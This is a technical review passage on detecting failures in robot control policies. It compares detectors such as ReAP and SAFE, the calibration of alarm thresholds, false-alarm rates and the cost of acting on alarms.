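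RoboMonitor assesses what has already happened, while *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also assesses a movement before the robot makes it. Its detector uses a general-purpose image network and a smaller trained network to condense the current images into 256 numbers, from which it computes a risk score. Its predictor uses those numbers and the control policy's proposed movements to estimate what the 256 numbers will be afterwards. The detector's scoring formula then converts this estimate into a future risk score. ReAP raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold.

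Training requires only the outcome of each run. The target risk stays at 0 throughout a successful run and rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a failed one. This is crude, because the mistake that causes a failure may happen at any point in the run, but it avoids labelling the start of every failed run as a failure.

The predictor appears to use the proposed movements. With OpenVLA, it had a balanced accuracy of 76.4% by itself, which fell to 66.5% when Liu and colleagues substituted movements from another run of the same task. A predictor trained without information about the movements reached only 60.3%.

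The next table compares the complete ReAP system with SAFE's running-total version. The alarm time is the average share of a failed run that passes before the first alarm, counting a missed failure as 100%. RoboTwin is a simulator for two-armed robots, and Fast-WAM is another learned control policy.

| Control policy and tasks | ReAP accuracy | ReAP alarm time | SAFE accuracy | SAFE alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
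| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 77.0% | 33% | 68.7% | 64% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 86.5% | 40% | 86.9% | 38% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 78.5% | 31% | 66.8% | 61% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 77.9% | 59% | 55.9% | 72% |

ReAP did much better than SAFE in three settings and about the same in the other. FIPER was more accurate than ReAP with OpenVLA (80.8%) and π0.5 (81.5%), but its alarms came later. Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, with 40 test runs per task. Its balanced accuracy was 71%, 90% and 80%, compared with 69%, 89% and 68% for SAFE. The alarms never stopped the robot, so this test does not show whether they came early enough to prevent a failure.

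The detector takes 9.7 ms and does not have to wait for the control policy. The predictor must wait for the policy to propose a movement, which takes about 67 ms with π0.5, and then needs about 14 ms more.

### Inside or outside the control policy

Activations are attractive because the control policy has already computed them, and training a model to act seems to make them more informative. Bhardwaj and colleagues applied their linear formula to π0.5 and to PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built. The formula accounted for 83% of the variation in progress during successful runs with π0.5, compared with 69% with PaliGemma, which had no training in robot movements.

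The disadvantage is that each network has its own activations, so each needs its own detector. SAFE trained separate detectors for two versions of the same VLA model, each for a different type of robot, because the versions represented information differently. Training a new detector takes minutes, but collecting the runs takes far longer, and SAFE's real-robot test used 780 of them. A team that updates its control policy every month could spend much of that month collecting failures from the new version. Progress probes reduce this burden because the team can feed old recordings of successful runs through the new network.

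An outside watcher can in principle keep working when the control policy changes, but there is little evidence for this. RoboMonitor's test recordings included learned policies, a person controlling the robot remotely, and different control speeds, so the watcher did not depend on one source of movement. Liu and colleagues, however, trained a new ReAP for each combination of policy and tasks. Their results show that the method works with several policies, but not that a detector trained on one would work with another. A new policy may also fail in ways that the old one never did, which would affect any watcher trained on failures.

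The case that internal signals give earlier warnings is also weaker than it seems. An outside watcher based on a large vision-language model is slow and often has to wait until a mistake is visible, but ReAP's detector finishes before π0.5 has produced its next plan, and its alarms came much earlier than SAFE's in two of the four simulated settings. A detector that responds within a millisecond can still take half the run to detect a problem. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, the internal detectors caught at most 11% of failures in the first quarter of a run.

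Direct comparisons have given conflicting results, each favouring the researchers' own method. Park and colleagues found that Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 84.3%, against 71.2% for an outside watcher based on a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. That watcher took 2.3 seconds per step and declared a run a failure after a single bad judgement, a rule that tends to produce false alarms. Liu and colleagues found that their outside watcher usually outperformed SAFE.

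A watcher that reads activations may also share the control policy's mistakes. If the network misjudges whether the gripper is holding a cup, its activations may contain the same error. But in two of SAFE's simulated examples, SAFE raised an alarm when the robot missed its grasp and carried on to the placing movement as if it held the object. An outside watcher with its own image network is more likely to make different mistakes, although it may depend on the same cameras.

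Starting with an internal detector takes fewer resources when the control policy rarely changes and its developers can read its activations. An outside watcher makes more sense when the policy changes often or comes from a supplier who does not provide access to the network. A robot could run both, since a detector like SAFE adds almost no computation.

### When elapsed time gives the answer away

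Failed runs tend to last longest because many simulators stop as soon as the robot completes the task, while a robot that fails keeps trying until the time limit. A detector could then separate failures from successes perfectly by counting steps. Römer and colleagues raised this objection to STAC, but it also applies to any score that grows with time or takes the highest value in a run.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured the effect on 500 simulated runs. Successful runs had a median of 13 plans, and failed runs had 28. The number of plans alone separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 1.000. The paper then tested four detectors on whole runs and on just the first five plans, which every run reached. Three measure how much a plan changes when the software rewords the instruction, alters the image or adds noise to the activations. The fourth compares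 successive plans, as in VLA-FAIL.

| Signal | AUROC, whole run | AUROC, first five plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Altered image | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Noise in activations | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Successive plans | 1.000 | 0.629 |

On the shortened runs, none of the detectors was clearly better than guessing. Only 14 of the 500 runs failed, so the test could have missed a modest effect. But the near-perfect results for whole runs were misleading.

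To deal with this problem, SAFE cut every run of a LIBERO task to the length of the shortest one before computing the AUROC. In its other simulator and on the real arm, all runs of a task lasted equally long, whether or not they succeeded. SAFE's results may look modest beside those of other studies partly for this reason.

Cutting every run to the length of the fastest success can remove the failure that a detector is meant to catch. If the fastest success takes 10 seconds and another run goes wrong after 15, the shortened recording contains nothing unusual, yet the detector still loses credit for not flagging it. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* avoids this with a method from survival analysis. At each step, it compares only the runs still in progress, so every run in the comparison has lasted equally long. When the method was applied to a harder set of 500 runs with 51 failures,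 rewording the instruction gave a weak signal from the first plan, with an AUROC of about 0.60. Comparing successive plans and adding noise to the activations were no better than guessing at first but reached 0.70 to 0.79 by about the twelfth plan. These two signals are therefore informative, but only later in a run. The later figures are less certain because few runs were still in progress, and the successful ones among them were unusually slow.

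The same problem complicates the results for progress probes, whose score includes elapsed time by design. If successful runs last 20 seconds on average, the expected share remaining after 30 seconds is −50%. Even if the formula correctly gives the remaining work as zero, the score is 0.50, higher than for the robot that was well behind after 10 seconds. Taking the highest score in each run therefore tends to give long runs higher scores, and part of the 0.91 for whole runs may come from elapsed time.

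Time-varying thresholds don't necessarily solve the problem. Park and colleagues extend each successful calibration run to a common length by repeating its final score, so a score that kept rising would exceed the threshold once a failed run had outlasted the successful ones. Their detector does more than track elapsed time, since its alarms come close to when the failure begins, but the extra length of failed runs could still raise its accuracy.

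Liu and colleagues use a measure that gives more credit for earlier alarms, which reduces the advantage of waiting without removing it. If every successful run ended within half the time limit, a timer that sounded at the halfway point would detect every failure with no false alarms. The measure averages the credit for early detection, here 50%, with the share of successful runs without a false alarm, here 100%, so the timer would score 75%. ReAP scored between 65% and 78% in its simulated tests. Successful runs in those tests may not have ended so early, but the example shows why *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* treats run length as a baseline that every detector should have to beat.

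A timer is a useful part of a watcher, because a robot that has taken twice as long as usual probably needs help. But a developer can add one without collecting any failures, and if the robot dropped a cup, the timer would go off long afterwards.

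## How high to set the alarm threshold

Someone has to choose the score at which a watcher raises an alarm, whether it learns from successes or from failures. Xu and colleagues set this threshold by conformal calibration, which they present as a statistical guarantee that false alarms will stay below a chosen rate. Others treat the threshold more as a setting. Römer and colleagues use the same method but say there is generally no best level. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, use a simple percentile of past scores and call it a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee. If the guarantee holds on a working robot, a developer can promise a customer a false-alarm rate before the robot arrives; otherwise, someone has to measure the rate on site.

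### Conformal calibration

The developer collects n successful runs that were not used to train the watcher and records the highest score, or peak, in each. If the next run also succeeds and nothing distinguishes it from the earlier ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the peaks are ranked together. If the threshold is the kth smallest of the n recorded peaks, the new run causes a false alarm only if its peak ranks among the top n + 1 − k, which has probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). To keep that probability at or below a target α, k must be at least (n + 1)(1 − α), so the developer rounds this value up to get k.

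With 50 successful runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the formula gives 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest peak. A new successful run has a 2 in 51 chance of exceeding it, or 3.9%. Without the 1 added to n, the formula would give the 48th smallest peak, and the chance of a false alarm would rise to 5.9%, above the target. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a detector that represents the scene as a graph of objects, leaves out this correction and so describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

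A 1% target needs at least 99 runs. With 50 runs, the formula gives 50.49, which rounds up to 51, but there are only 50 peaks. The highest threshold available is the largest recorded peak, and the chance that a new run exceeds it is 1 in n + 1, where n is the number of recorded runs. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 runs, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999.

A small calibration set can also make the watcher less sensitive. In the example of ten invented runs, the six successful ones peaked at 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.70. The lowest false-alarm rate they can support is one in seven, which requires a threshold of 0.70. At that threshold, the watcher catches only two of the four failures. Accepting a rate of two in seven lowers the threshold to 0.45, and the watcher then catches three of the four.

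The promised false-alarm rate is an average over many possible calibration sets, as Agia points out, but a developer has only one. With 50 calibration runs and a 5% target, the threshold's true false-alarm rate has a 28% chance of exceeding 5% and a 3% chance of exceeding 10%. With 19 runs, these chances are 38% and 14%.

The method works fairly well in familiar conditions. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested it on four surgical tasks. A simulated robot picked up a needle and put a ring over a post, and a physical one pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a tube. For each task they used 19 successful runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, so the threshold was the largest of the 19 peak scores. They counted false alarms in 80 other successful runs. Across 14 combinations of score and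 camera, the rate ranged from 0% to 7.5%, and only one combination exceeded 5%. A vision-language model that gave yes-or-no verdicts, and so had no threshold to calibrate, raised false alarms in 12.5% of the runs with one camera and 16.2% with the other.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A low false-alarm rate doesn't show that a watcher detects failures. A score made of random numbers would satisfy the guarantee by flagging only about 5% of the successful runs, but it would also flag only about 5% of the failed ones. In Huang and colleagues' test, scores calibrated the same way detected anywhere from 1.6% to 95.6% of 320 failures. The best and worst scores came from the same network, which was trained on successful demonstrations to predict how the camera image would change after the robot's next commands. The best score measures how poorly the actual image from the wrist camera fits the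 prediction, while the worst measures how much the predictions for the fixed camera differ from one another.

Agia argues that a watcher that raises many false alarms is impractical, so he guarantees a limit on them. He does not guarantee detection, because that would require failed runs. His guarantee for Sentinel covers only the comparison of successive plans, not the video check that runs beside it.

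The ranking argument assumes that the new run comes from the same source as the old ones. Formally, the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change how likely the results are. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changed surroundings, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as things that break this condition, and recommends refitting thresholds in long deployments.

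A modest change between calibration and test conditions can push the false alarm rate above its target. *MOON* (2026) studies simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. Calibration used new paths through the training buildings, while testing used unseen buildings. On one benchmark, the watcher raised false alarms in 13.0% of 1,173 successful runs against a target of 10%, an excess too large to be chance. On another, the rate was 8.0% against a target of 7.5%, a difference chance could easily explain.

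Römer and colleagues found a wider gap. Averaged over ten targets from 1% to 10%, with a mean of 5.5%, the two types of threshold their proof covers raised false alarms in 13% and 16% of successful runs. One likely reason is that they altered many of the test scenes, for instance by changing the size of the blocks, and the proof does not cover such changes. They also calibrated on their training runs, although they acknowledge that the proof strictly requires separate ones. For the two real-world tasks, they had only 10 successful runs each, which is enough for the 10% target but not for the stricter ones.

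### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold has to sit above the highest score that good runs normally reach, even if they reach it only for a moment. In this invented example, scores rise whenever the gripper closes on an object, because the hand blocks the wrist camera:

| Stage | Average score in good runs | Usual spread | Threshold (average + 2 × spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
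| Grasping | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Carrying | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

A score of 0.50 is normal during the grasp but suspicious while the robot carries the object. The varying threshold flags this score during the carry, but a constant threshold of 0.80 would not.

Xu and colleagues' FAIL-Detect builds such a threshold, called a band, from two groups of successful runs. The first group gives the average score at each step and the spread, which is based on how far those runs strayed from the average, excluding the most extreme runs. For each run in the second group, the software calculates how many spreads the score rose above the average at each step and keeps the largest number. It then ranks these numbers to find the multiplier, which is 2 in the example. Because each run contributes one number, the ranking argument still applies and the target covers the whole run.

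Dividing the runs leaves fewer for setting the multiplier, which limits how low the target can be. Park and colleagues put 30% of the runs in the first group and 70% in the second, as do Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues had 20 calibration runs for two of their real-robot tasks, so this split would leave 14 for the multiplier, enough for a target of 6.7% but not 5%.

A simpler approach is to set the threshold at each step to a percentile of past scores at that step. This gives no guarantee for the run as a whole, because a run that stays within the limit at one step has many more chances to exceed it at later steps. FIPER's looser threshold was of this type and interrupted about a third of successful runs, while its stricter one was constant. A band fell in between, detecting 72% of failures with false alarms in 16% of successful runs. Although only the per-step percentiles lack the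 guarantee, Römer and colleagues used them for FIPER's main results because they gave the best balance of accuracy and early warning.

Thresholds that vary during a run also depend on the robot keeping to the expected timing. If clutter slows the robot, it may still be grasping when the threshold has already dropped to the level for carrying. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* keeps its threshold constant for this reason. Liu and colleagues tried matching runs by the share completed, or by broad stages, instead of by elapsed time. A live watcher can only estimate the share completed, because the end time isn't yet known.

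Huang and colleagues' test suggests that the better choice depends on the score. Both types of threshold had a 5% target:

| Score | Detected, constant | False alarms, constant | Detected, band | False alarms, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with predicted image, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| logpZO, wrist camera | 61.9% | 2.5% | 65.3% | 1.2% |
| Plan entropy | 29.4% | 0% | 10.0% | 17.5% |

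The band helped logpZO a little but made plan entropy much worse on both measures. Plan entropy's false-alarm rate was 17.5%, more than three times the target, even though nobody had altered the conditions in those runs.

A small calibration set can make a monitor much less sensitive to failures. When Huang and colleagues instead set thresholds using the test results, allowing each score false alarms in up to 5% of the test runs for each task, plan entropy detected 54.1% of failures instead of 29.4%. With only 19 calibration runs, a single unusual success can push a constant threshold too high. A developer cannot use test results to set a threshold for future runs, but could get closer to such a threshold by collecting a larger number of successful runs for calibration.

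### False alarms per step and per run

Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is low depends on whether it is measured per step or per run. If a watcher has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in a 200-step run is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Real steps are not independent, because a score that is high now will probably still be high a tenth of a second later. False alarms therefore come in clusters, and the rate per run is usually lower than the formula gives. How much lower depends on the score, so the developer has to measure the rate by counting the runs that contain a false alarm.

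*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the same problem in software that follows an object through a video. An ordinary statistical test assumes that the amount of data is fixed in advance. Checking the result after every new image, and stopping as soon as it looks significant, produces more false discoveries than the test allows for.

Ranking the peaks of whole runs avoids this, but only for runs no longer than those in the calibration set. A patrol robot may work all day without a natural end to its run. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a stronger guarantee that limits the chance of the watcher raising any false alarm, however long it operates. The guarantee applies as long as the robot's behaviour is consistent with a probabilistic model written beforehand, so somebody has to supply a realistic enough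 model.

### The OpenVLA warning study

Mahato and Ren's experiment shows that a score can separate good steps from bad ones very well and still produce constant warnings. They ran a version of OpenVLA on five simulated household tasks, 20 times each, under several conditions. The robot succeeded in 57 of 100 runs with unaltered images, but in only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

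At each step, they recorded activations from one of three layers. They trained a probe, a weighted sum of the activations converted into a number between 0 and 1, to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure. They tested it on the last 15 steps, using the failed runs with the rectangle. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 with layer 16, 0.952 with layer 8 and 0.801 with layer 10. A rival score, which measures how much the robot's chosen movement changes when the image shifts slightly, reached 0.496, no better than guessing.

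Mahato and Ren turned the probe's scores into warnings by setting a threshold at the 95th percentile of all step scores from runs with unaltered images. A warning started after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasted three steps, and no new warning could start for another five steps. The layer-16 probe gave 3.32 warnings per run, compared with between 3.97 and 6.05 for the other layers and a simpler kind of probe.

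These results are compatible because each run contains many ordinary steps. An AUROC of 0.972 means that a random ordinary step outscores a random step before a failure 2.8% of the time. The share of time spent under warning implies that runs lasted about 380 steps, so around ten ordinary steps in each could outscore a typical step before a failure. The threshold made false alarms more likely, because 5% of steps exceed the 95th percentile by definition. That is about 19 steps per run, so several warnings per run were likely however good the probe was. Setting the threshold at a percentile of the peak scores from successful runs would have limited false alarms, but the experiment does not show how many failures the probe would then have caught.

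The figure of 3.32 is not a false-alarm rate in the usual sense. The study calls runs "clean" if their images were unaltered, but 43 of the original 100 failed, so some of the warnings may have been correct. The robot also received a dummy command during each warning, which changed the course of the run. Mahato and Ren counted the warnings in the same runs they had used to compute the threshold, so the count does not predict how many warnings new runs would produce.

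The AUROC is probably too high as well. The training and test runs shared tasks, starting states and a random seed, so the probe may have learned to detect particular arrangements of objects instead of signs of failure. An automatic rule set the time of each failure, using the timeout if it found no earlier mistake. In runs that ended in a timeout, a probe could score well just by detecting that the run was nearly over.

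When Mahato and Ren tested the probe on jittered images, which it had not seen in training, its AUROC fell to 0.689, even with the same starting states. They also tried altered colours, but the robot did not fail in any of 100 runs, which is odd given its 43 failures with unaltered images. They acknowledge most of these limits and conclude only that the activations contain information associated with failure, not that the probe could predict failures in new runs.

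### Calibrating for changed conditions

Xu and colleagues deal with changed conditions by setting a new threshold for each setting, which is possible only after the change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare the watcher in advance. They start with SAFE, the detector that reads a VLA model's activations, and make the robot repeat its tasks with an irrelevant object in the scene or a reworded instruction. They add these altered runs to the data used to train the detector, calibrate its threshold, or both.

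The tests covered simulation and a real arm, under changes that included clutter, new objects and different lighting. With altered runs in both training and calibration, the average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.71 to 0.75 and from 0.86 to 0.87 in the two simulated settings, and from 0.41 to 0.54 and from 0.75 to 0.81 in the two real-arm settings. But these scores are averaged over target false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%, and a 90% target permits false alarms in nine out of ten successful runs. In the weakest of the four settings, always predicting failure would have given an F1 of 0.73, better than any version of the detector.

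The results at a 5% target are more relevant to a working robot, and they look different. The table gives F1 at that target, and π0-FAST is a variant of π0:

| Setting | SAFE | Altered runs in calibration only | In training only | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Real arm, π0 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
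| Real arm, π0-FAST | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Training on altered runs improved the detector in every setting. Using them only for calibration lowered F1 each time, though mostly by very little. This is probably because successful runs in altered scenes have higher scores, so including them raises the threshold and the detector misses more failures. That may be acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms, but Rajaprakash and colleagues do not report the false-alarm rate at each target, so their results do not show that the altered runs brought false alarms closer to the target rate.

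Adding more varied runs, with different lighting, table colours and sentence structures, usually gave worse results than using only extra objects and simple rewording. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change in arbitrary ways.

Even a perfect mixture of calibration runs would guarantee only an average false-alarm rate. If one scene in five is cluttered, a watcher could raise false alarms in 1% of successful runs in tidy scenes and 21% in cluttered ones and still meet a 5% target overall. A developer who knows where the clutter will be can avoid this by setting separate thresholds, but each one needs its own successful runs for calibration. Qin and colleagues' environment profiles could store these thresholds.

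### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Conformal calibration is a better starting point than an arbitrary percentile, because it uses the right unit and shows when there are too few runs for the target false-alarm rate. The choice of target still depends on the consequences of a false alarm. The calibrated rate may not hold on a working robot, and the most useful evidence would be false alarms per operating hour on runs not used to train the detector, choose its settings or calibrate it.

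False alarms are easier to interpret per hour than per run. If the fetching robot completes 30 successful runs an hour, a 5% false-alarm rate means at least 12 false alarms in an eight-hour shift, and a 1% rate means two or three. An hourly count also includes repeated alarms within a run, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues, like most researchers, count a successful run with five alarms the same as a run with one. At Mahato and Ren's 3.32 warnings per run, this robot's supervisor would receive about 100 warnings an hour.

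Such a test has to be fairly large. Huang and colleagues' best score raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 9%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 successful runs without a false alarm. The fetching robot could complete these in only ten hours, but runs from a single day would include few of the changes that break exchangeability, so they should be spread over weeks and several sites.

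Developers would then need to publish the measured false-alarm rate beside the promised one. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), a study of forecasting software, recommends reporting the raw number of alarms on clean data with every guarantee of this type. In its tests, detectors meant to limit the rate of false alarms raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tried. If robots' measured rates stay close to the target from site to site, a developer can reasonably promise that rate to the next customer. If they are two or three times the target, as in Römer and colleagues' tests, the developer should treat the target only as an adjustable setting and choose it using alarm counts from the site.

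## When an alarm is worth acting on

The share of alarms that are right depends partly on how often the robot fails, so a developer cannot work it out from a reliable false-alarm rate alone. Suppose the fetching robot fails in 2% of 1,000 runs, and its watcher detects 90% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. The watcher flags 18 of the 20 failed runs but also 49 of the 980 successful ones, so only 18 of its 67 alarms, or 27%, are right. If the robot failed in 20% of its runs, 180 of the watcher's 220 alarms would be right, or 82%. As a robot fails less often, a larger share of its watcher's alarms will be false, even if the watcher stays the same.

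Whether 27% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the robot only slows down for a second, catching 18 failures is worth 49 unnecessary slowdowns. If somebody has to walk across the building each time, that person may soon stop coming. Most studies of watchers nevertheless grade them only on prediction, with measures such as AUROC and balanced accuracy. These measures are practical because researchers can compute them from recordings before anyone has decided how the robot should respond. Other researchers argue that a watcher is useful only if acting on its alarms gives better results than ignoring them.

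### Accurate predictions and harmful interventions

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) shows that acting on accurate alarms can make performance worse, though in software agents rather than robots. A small language model read each agent's steps and predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On a set of research questions, this cut one agent's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while another's fell by at most four points.

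An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded, so it helps overall only if it rescues more runs than it spoils. In a pilot test with simulated household tasks, interventions rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes. At those rates, intervening helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time (0.56/(0.12 + 0.56)). This agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the best intervention raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

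For the fetching robot, rescuing half of the 18 runs that the watcher correctly flags would add nine successes. But if the response to alarms also spoils more than nine of the 49 runs that the watcher flags by mistake, the robot would complete more tasks without a watcher.

Making the failure score a more accurate probability doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) compares actions taken from the same point in a software agent's run. When the score was above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. These cases were mixed together along the scale, so no threshold could separate them. A standard correction reduced the score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions.

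### Returning a robot to an earlier moment

In a simulator, researchers can restore the same moment many times and try different responses. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, did this with π0.5 and a version of OpenVLA on household tasks. They recorded 1,562 runs, including 262 failures, and saved the complete state of the simulator and the control policy every eight or ten steps. They then started 128,340 new branches from these saved states.

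In some branches the robot continued. In others it first ran a fixed recovery routine: it froze, lowered the arm and opened the gripper if it had been closing, then drew the arm back and returned control to the policy. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran four branches per response for each moment, or 16 if the result was close. They call a moment recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the robot has at least a 50% chance of succeeding in the time left.

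This table covers the 66 failures of the OpenVLA version on LIBERO-Plus, where each run could last up to 220 steps.

| Response | Failures with a recoverable moment | Median last recoverable step |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 14 of 66 | 44 |
| Recovery routine | 33 of 66 | 64 |
| Either | 34 of 66 | 64 |

The other 32 failures had no saved moment at which an alarm could have led to a reliable rescue with either response. A better recovery routine might rescue some of them. Continuing worked only because small random errors that the researchers added to the arm's movements occasionally changed the outcome. Without those errors, continuing failed in all 61 runs that they could replay exactly, but 31 of those runs still had recoverable moments when the arm used the recovery routine.

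The routine wasn't always an improvement. With π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable at some point under each response, but the chance to recover ended earlier with the routine, at a median of step 70 instead of step 90. When the researchers weakened the OpenVLA version by adding more movement errors, the routine reduced recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51 in one test and from 51 to 41 out of 87 in another. So whether a robot can still recover depends on the response as well as its situation.

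Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then tested five watchers. One measures the time since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre, another measures how jerky the commands are, two read activations as *SAFE* does, and the fifth measures disagreement among sampled plans. Not every watcher suited every test, which left 15 combinations of watcher and test set. They applied five standard measures of detection and timing to each combination, and the watchers passed in 61 of the 75 cases. They then compared the cost of stopping and resetting the robot at each alarm with the cost of ignoring all alarms, and no combination had a clearly lower cost.

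The tests overlap, so the tallies are only a rough summary. Failing to show a saving also does not prove a loss. Run length inflated the detection results, because every failure ended in a timeout. When only the early part of each run was scored, the AUROC of the watcher that counts time without movement fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping and resetting still pays. With all costs measured in resets, it is

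break-even rate = p/(1 − p) × (d × S)/(R + C).

Here p is the share of runs that fail, so p/(1 − p) is the number of failures per success. The detection rate is d, and S is the average running cost that an alarm saves by ending a run that would fail. R is the cost of an unnecessary reset, less any running cost saved by stopping a run that would have succeeded. C is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a watcher, which the robot incurs again after each false alarm.

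Suppose 10% of runs fail, a reset costs 1, a failed run costs 0.3 and a successful run costs 0.2. Let C be the expected total cost of trying until a run succeeds. If the first run fails, the total is 0.3 for that run, 1 for the reset and another C for starting again, so C = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.3 + 1 + C). This gives a C of about 0.344.

A detector that stops every failed run immediately has d = 1 and S = 0.3. If its false alarms come just before a successful run would have finished, they save no running time, so R = 1. The break-even rate is (0.1/0.9) × 0.3/1.344, or 2.5%. If the false alarms come at the start, each saves 0.2 of running cost, so R falls to 0.8 and the break-even rate rises to 2.9%.

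The break-even false-alarm rate is low because a failed run needs a reset anyway. A correct alarm saves only the time the robot would have spent failing, whereas a false alarm adds a reset and another attempt. In 1,000 runs, catching 100 failures saves 30 resets' worth of time, and about 22 false alarms use up that saving, at 1.344 resets' worth each. If only 2% of runs fail, as with the fetching robot, the break-even rate is about 0.5% even for a detector that catches every failure, so the robot's 5% false-alarm rate would be about ten times too high.

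Real watchers have less room for error because they miss some failures and detect others late. The table shows the results for the watcher that counts time without movement, with its threshold set for a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | OpenVLA version | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures detected | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average alarm step in failed runs, out of 220 | 133 | 129 |
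| Break-even rate, perfect detector | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |
| Break-even rate, this watcher | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Measured false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

With the OpenVLA version, acting on the alarms raised the number of resets per completed task by 28%, from 0.297 to 0.381. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every run still going at step 168 raised it by only 0.004.

These results assume that a typical successful run costs a tenth as much as a reset. Raising that ratio to half reduced the loss but did not remove it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tried choosing thresholds to minimise cost, but in five of eight cases the chosen threshold produced no alarms in the test. Stopping reduced the cost in some tests where the robot failed more often. The largest saving came from a *SAFE*-style detector on a weakened control policy that failed in 34% of its runs.

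### Injury, damage and repeated failures

The calculation leaves out injury and damage, which are the main reasons to stop many robots. In the earlier example with 10% failures, suppose each failure also causes damage worth five resets unless the watcher stops it in time. Each correct alarm then saves 5.3 instead of 0.3, and C rises to 0.9. The break-even rate for the perfect detector becomes (0.1/0.9) × 5.3/1.9, or 31%. For a robot that could crush someone's hand, a developer could reasonably accept far more false alarms than the earlier 2.5%. But a late alarm doesn't prevent the damage, so detecting danger before contact matters more than the detection rate for whole runs.

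The cost model also assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that the cause of a failure determines whether a retry can help. If the fetching robot dropped a cup because of an unlucky grasp, another attempt will probably work. If the cup is too wide for the robot's gripper, resetting after an early alarm only brings the next failure sooner, and the robot needs a different tool or help from a person.

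The model also does not count broken operating rules. A watcher that slows a speeding robot near a person may make every task take longer and still be working as intended. The results of *RESCUE* are therefore good evidence against stopping and resetting a fairly reliable robot whenever it seems likely to run out of time, but they do not show that watchers are useless. Prediction measures can still quickly rule out poor watchers, but choosing among the rest requires testing the response that the robot will use.

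### Cheaper responses

When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used the recovery routine instead of a reset, the extra cost of acting on the same alarms fell by a factor of between 3 and 13. However, no watcher clearly saved money on the two stronger control policies.

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit from an even milder response. While the robot carries out a plan, CheckVLA predicts how the camera images should change. If the real images differ too much from the prediction, the control policy revises the remaining movements without stopping the robot. In simulated household tasks, this raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%, with a harm rate of 2.7%.

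In another test, the researchers disturbed the robot and compared several responses to identical alarms. Waiting for the current plan to end rescued 7.4% of runs and harmed 4.8%. Rewriting all the movements that could still be changed rescued 13.2% but harmed 6.8%. The best method, which kept more of the old plan when the alarm was mild, rescued 16.9% and harmed 2.8%. With the same watcher, this method rescued more than twice as many runs as waiting did.

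Slowing down can delay the task even less. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) tested a real arm carrying a box on a flat tray at full speed. They repeated runs with an emergency stop at different times to find the last moment when stopping kept the box on the tray, and they counted any later alarm as an error. In one run that should have taken 1.2 s, the box fell after 0.86 s. When the arm slowed in proportion to the estimated risk, it finished in 1.3 s without dropping the box. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 s.

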